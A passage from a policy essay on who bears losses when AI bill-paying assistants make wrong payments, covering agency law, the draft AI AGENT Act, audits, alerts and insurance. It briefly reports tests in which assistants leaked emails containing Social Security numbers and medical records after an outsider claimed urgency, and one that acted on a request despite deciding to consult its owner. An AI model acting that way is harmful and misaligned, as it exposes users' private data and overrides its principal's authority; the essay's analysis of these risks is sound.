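If the user has dementia, she may not understand the shut-off warning, and the payments could continue. If they did so for a year, she would lose $3,360. Her brother's power of attorney ends if she becomes incapacitated, and he might notice that she has changed. Under its May 2026 agreement, Wells Fargo would end a human delegate's access after receiving a request to remove him and written notice of the account owner's incapacity from a reliable source, such as a court. An assistant using her password would probably keep making payments until somebody changed the password. A guardian could argue that the assistant's authority ended when she lost capacity, but the bank would reply that nobody had told it.

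Suppose next that a criminal sent the invoices, using Valley Electric's name. A careful human agent who fell for them might owe the user nothing, and a payee who fell for them would have a good argument that he had not misused her benefits. AI assistants can fall for cruder tricks. Cheong and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and colleagues in which assistants disclosed 124 emails, with contents such as Social Security numbers and medical records, after an outsider described a request as urgent. In another case, an assistant concluded that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request but carried it out anyway.

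The user would have a much stronger claim if the criminal had stolen her password from the provider and made the payments himself. If she told the bank as soon as she found out, she should lose no more than $50 of the $840. But if the bank had sent the statement showing the first payment on January 31, her 60 days to report it would have ended on April 1. She could be liable for a fourth payment made after that date but before she reported the theft on April 5.

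If Valley Heating paid the provider a 5% commission on each payment, or $42 in total, the provider's position would change but the bank's would not. Under agency law, an agent who breaches the duty of loyalty may have to hand over any profit as well as compensate the principal for her loss. To rely on this rule, the user would have to discover the commission and persuade a court that the provider was her agent.

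Senator Warner's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make this second step less important. It would bar an assistant from managing a user's accounts in a way that benefits the assistant at the user's expense, and no contract could waive that rule. The wording is odd, because software cannot benefit from a commission. A court would presumably read the rule as covering benefits to the provider, but the drafters could easily make that explicit.

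### One fault, 100,000 users

Now suppose the provider has 10 million users, and a software update makes the assistant confuse companies with similar names. As a result, 100,000 users lose $840 each, or $84 million in total.

Few of them have a good reason to pursue the money on their own. A claim that takes 15 hours and $75 in fees costs a user $450 if she values her time at $25 an hour. With an even chance of winning $840, she gets back $420 on average, so claiming loses her $30. Some users will be angry enough to claim anyway. If 500 do and half of them win, the provider pays $210,000, or 0.25% of what its users lost. A provider that considered only this cost would not spend $1 million to prevent the fault.

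Group lawsuits would help, but providers' terms often bar them. Law firms have sometimes got around such bans by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, which can leave the company owing a fee on each. This works only if users have noticed their losses and signed up with a firm.

Dealing with a shared fault all at once can be much cheaper. An inspector who finds that one payee has stolen learns little about whether the next one has. But once somebody traces a software fault in one user's records, the provider can search everyone else's for the same error. Suppose the investigation costs $500,000 and each refund costs $5 to process.

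| | 100,000 separate claims | One investigation with automatic refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pursuing or processing claims | $45 million | $1 million |
| Cost per affected user | $450 | $10 |
| Who has to notice the problem | Every affected user | One user or one auditor |
| Money repaid | $42 million, if everyone claims and half win | $84 million |

An auditor might also find the fault before any user does. Suppose the auditor picked 500 users at random and checked all their January payments. Because the fault affects 1% of users, the sample would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one affected user. Even if the auditor recognized only half of the false payments, the chance of finding one would be about 92%. At $20 a user, the check would cost $10,000. If the provider then stopped the payments before February, its users would lose $28 million instead of $84 million.

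Small samples usually miss rare faults. If the fault affected only 1,000 of the 10 million users, a sample of 500 would have about a 5% chance of including anyone affected. The provider would then have to rely on complaints, or on software that checked every payment.

### Registration, records and audits

Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it was then pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would require large platforms to offer access to AI assistants, but providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, before their assistants could use it.

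The June draft would let providers register by certifying their own compliance. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A provider that registered in December could make all three false payments before anyone evaluated it. Registration would still give the FTC a list of providers to inspect and the power to remove one that broke the rules.

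The draft would also require an assistant to record its actions in real time and show the user those records on request. The records would be much better evidence than a payee's yearly form. If they included the invoice and the assistant's reason for paying it, she could prove most of her claim against the provider. But she would still have to ask for them, and she had no reason to do so until April.

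Certification bodies would carry out periodic assessments, but the draft does not require them to check a random sample of real payments. The draft would disqualify a body that got most of its revenue from a single provider. A body could still earn all its revenue from providers as a group, which would give it a reason to be lenient. Certified providers would be presumed to have complied with the Act's duties, so a lenient certifier could make a user's complaint harder to prove.

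The draft bill might not cover the assistant in this case. It applies to assistants that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million American customers. Wells Fargo's new terms cover roughly 70 million digital banking customers, according to Faisal, so the bank might qualify, but a local credit union would not. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address assistants that control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill instead has assistants connect through separate interfaces, where platforms could identify them and cut them off.

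### Alerts to a trusted person

American stockbrokers have to ask their customers for a trusted contact, whom the firm may call if it suspects financial exploitation. A bill-paying assistant could, for example, offer to alert the user's brother whenever it was about to pay a company for the first time. He would have received a message about Valley Heating in January, and in most months he would receive nothing.

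This would be most useful to the user with dementia, who might not act on an alert of her own. The alert would also need to flag a change in the account receiving the money, because a forged invoice could carry Valley Electric's name. The assistant should not send these alerts itself, because it treated the payment as going to the usual company. Ordinary software that compared each payment's destination with earlier ones would be more reliable, and the bank could run it.

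### Bonds, insurance and repayment

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft AI AGENT Act does not address who bears a loss when an assistant with valid credentials acts without authorization. The Act might still lead to refunds after a large failure, because a violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, and the FTC can ask a court to order refunds for breaches of its consumer protection rules. The Act would also count each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine, so a fine of $100 per user would cost the provider $10 million after a fault that affected 100,000 people. But the FTC is unlikely to bring a case over one person's $840.

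Others would make the provider more directly liable. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Under such a rule, the user would have to show what her instruction was and that the assistant exceeded it, but not how the software went wrong. A provider might still argue that an instruction was vague, but that would be hard to do with "pay only Valley Electric and Northline Telephone."

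A promise to repay is worth little if the provider cannot afford it, and insurance is one way to address this. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering insurance, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, against losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. Such policies protect the business that buys them, so the user would benefit only if the business owed her money. If under its terms it owes her nothing, the insurer may have nothing to pay.

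The bond rule for nonprofit payees, which requires cover for at least a month of benefits, would be hard to copy. If each of the provider's 10 million users let it spend $300 a month, one month of payments would total $3 billion, about 36 times the $84 million loss. A regulator would need to base the bond on the losses a fault could plausibly cause before somebody stopped it, so faster detection would also make the bond cheaper.

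Shared faults are harder to insure than separate mistakes. An insurer that covers 100,000 careless brothers can expect a fairly steady number of claims each year, but one that covers a single assistant might receive no claims for five years and then 100,000 in one month. The second insurer would need a large reserve, or other insurers to share the risk. SSA avoids this problem because public money backs its guarantee.

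### Objections to making providers pay

Cost is the most obvious objection. If the provider spread the $84 million over all 10 million users, each would pay $8.40. That is affordable if such a fault is rare, but not if a new one appears every month. Luke Gebb, who runs innovation at American Express, gave a commercial answer in Kubinec's *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026). He expects assistants to improve and believes customers who trust them will make more purchases on the company's network. That answer is convincing for a card company that earns money from purchases, but less so for a provider that offers its assistant free. It also hasn't been tested much. In April 2026, Gebb said there had probably been as many press releases about purchases by assistants as actual purchases.

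Complete records also create a privacy problem, because a list of someone's bills can reveal an illness or a divorce. The draft bill would forbid providers to sell this information or use it for advertising. It would also let users have records deleted, but a user who did so might lose evidence she later needed to get her money back. Auditors could reduce the privacy risk by looking only at the user's instruction, the invoice, the payee and the amount, with her name removed. Some invoices would still be sensitive, so a user should be able to keep certain bills out of the sample.

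Guaranteed repayment may also make users careless. A user who knows she will get her $840 back has less reason to read her January statement, so the provider might have to refund three payments instead of one. Leaving her with the first $50 of the loss would give her some reason to check and still return $790. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's limits on customers' losses with giving people the confidence to use electronic payments. Some users would also lie about what they had asked for. A signed record of the instruction, like the kind American Express requires, would make this harder.

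The most difficult objection is that these rules could exclude small providers. Self-certified registration might cost little, but audits and insurance could be too expensive for a company with 2,000 users. The draft bill also counts a person who runs an assistant only for herself as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before her assistant could use a large platform's interface. That seems excessive, since she is the only user who could lose money.

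Lawmakers could copy SSA's approach and guarantee repayment only for users of providers above a certain size. SSA's threshold of 15 clients for individual payees would be far too low for software, because almost any commercial provider would exceed it. A threshold of 10,000 users would exempt most new companies, but users of a provider with 9,999 might get nothing back. As a compromise, lawmakers could let smaller providers make payments only from a separate account with a low balance. If that account were limited to $300 a month for each user, a company with 2,000 users could lose at most $600,000 of their money in a month, and could buy insurance for that amount.
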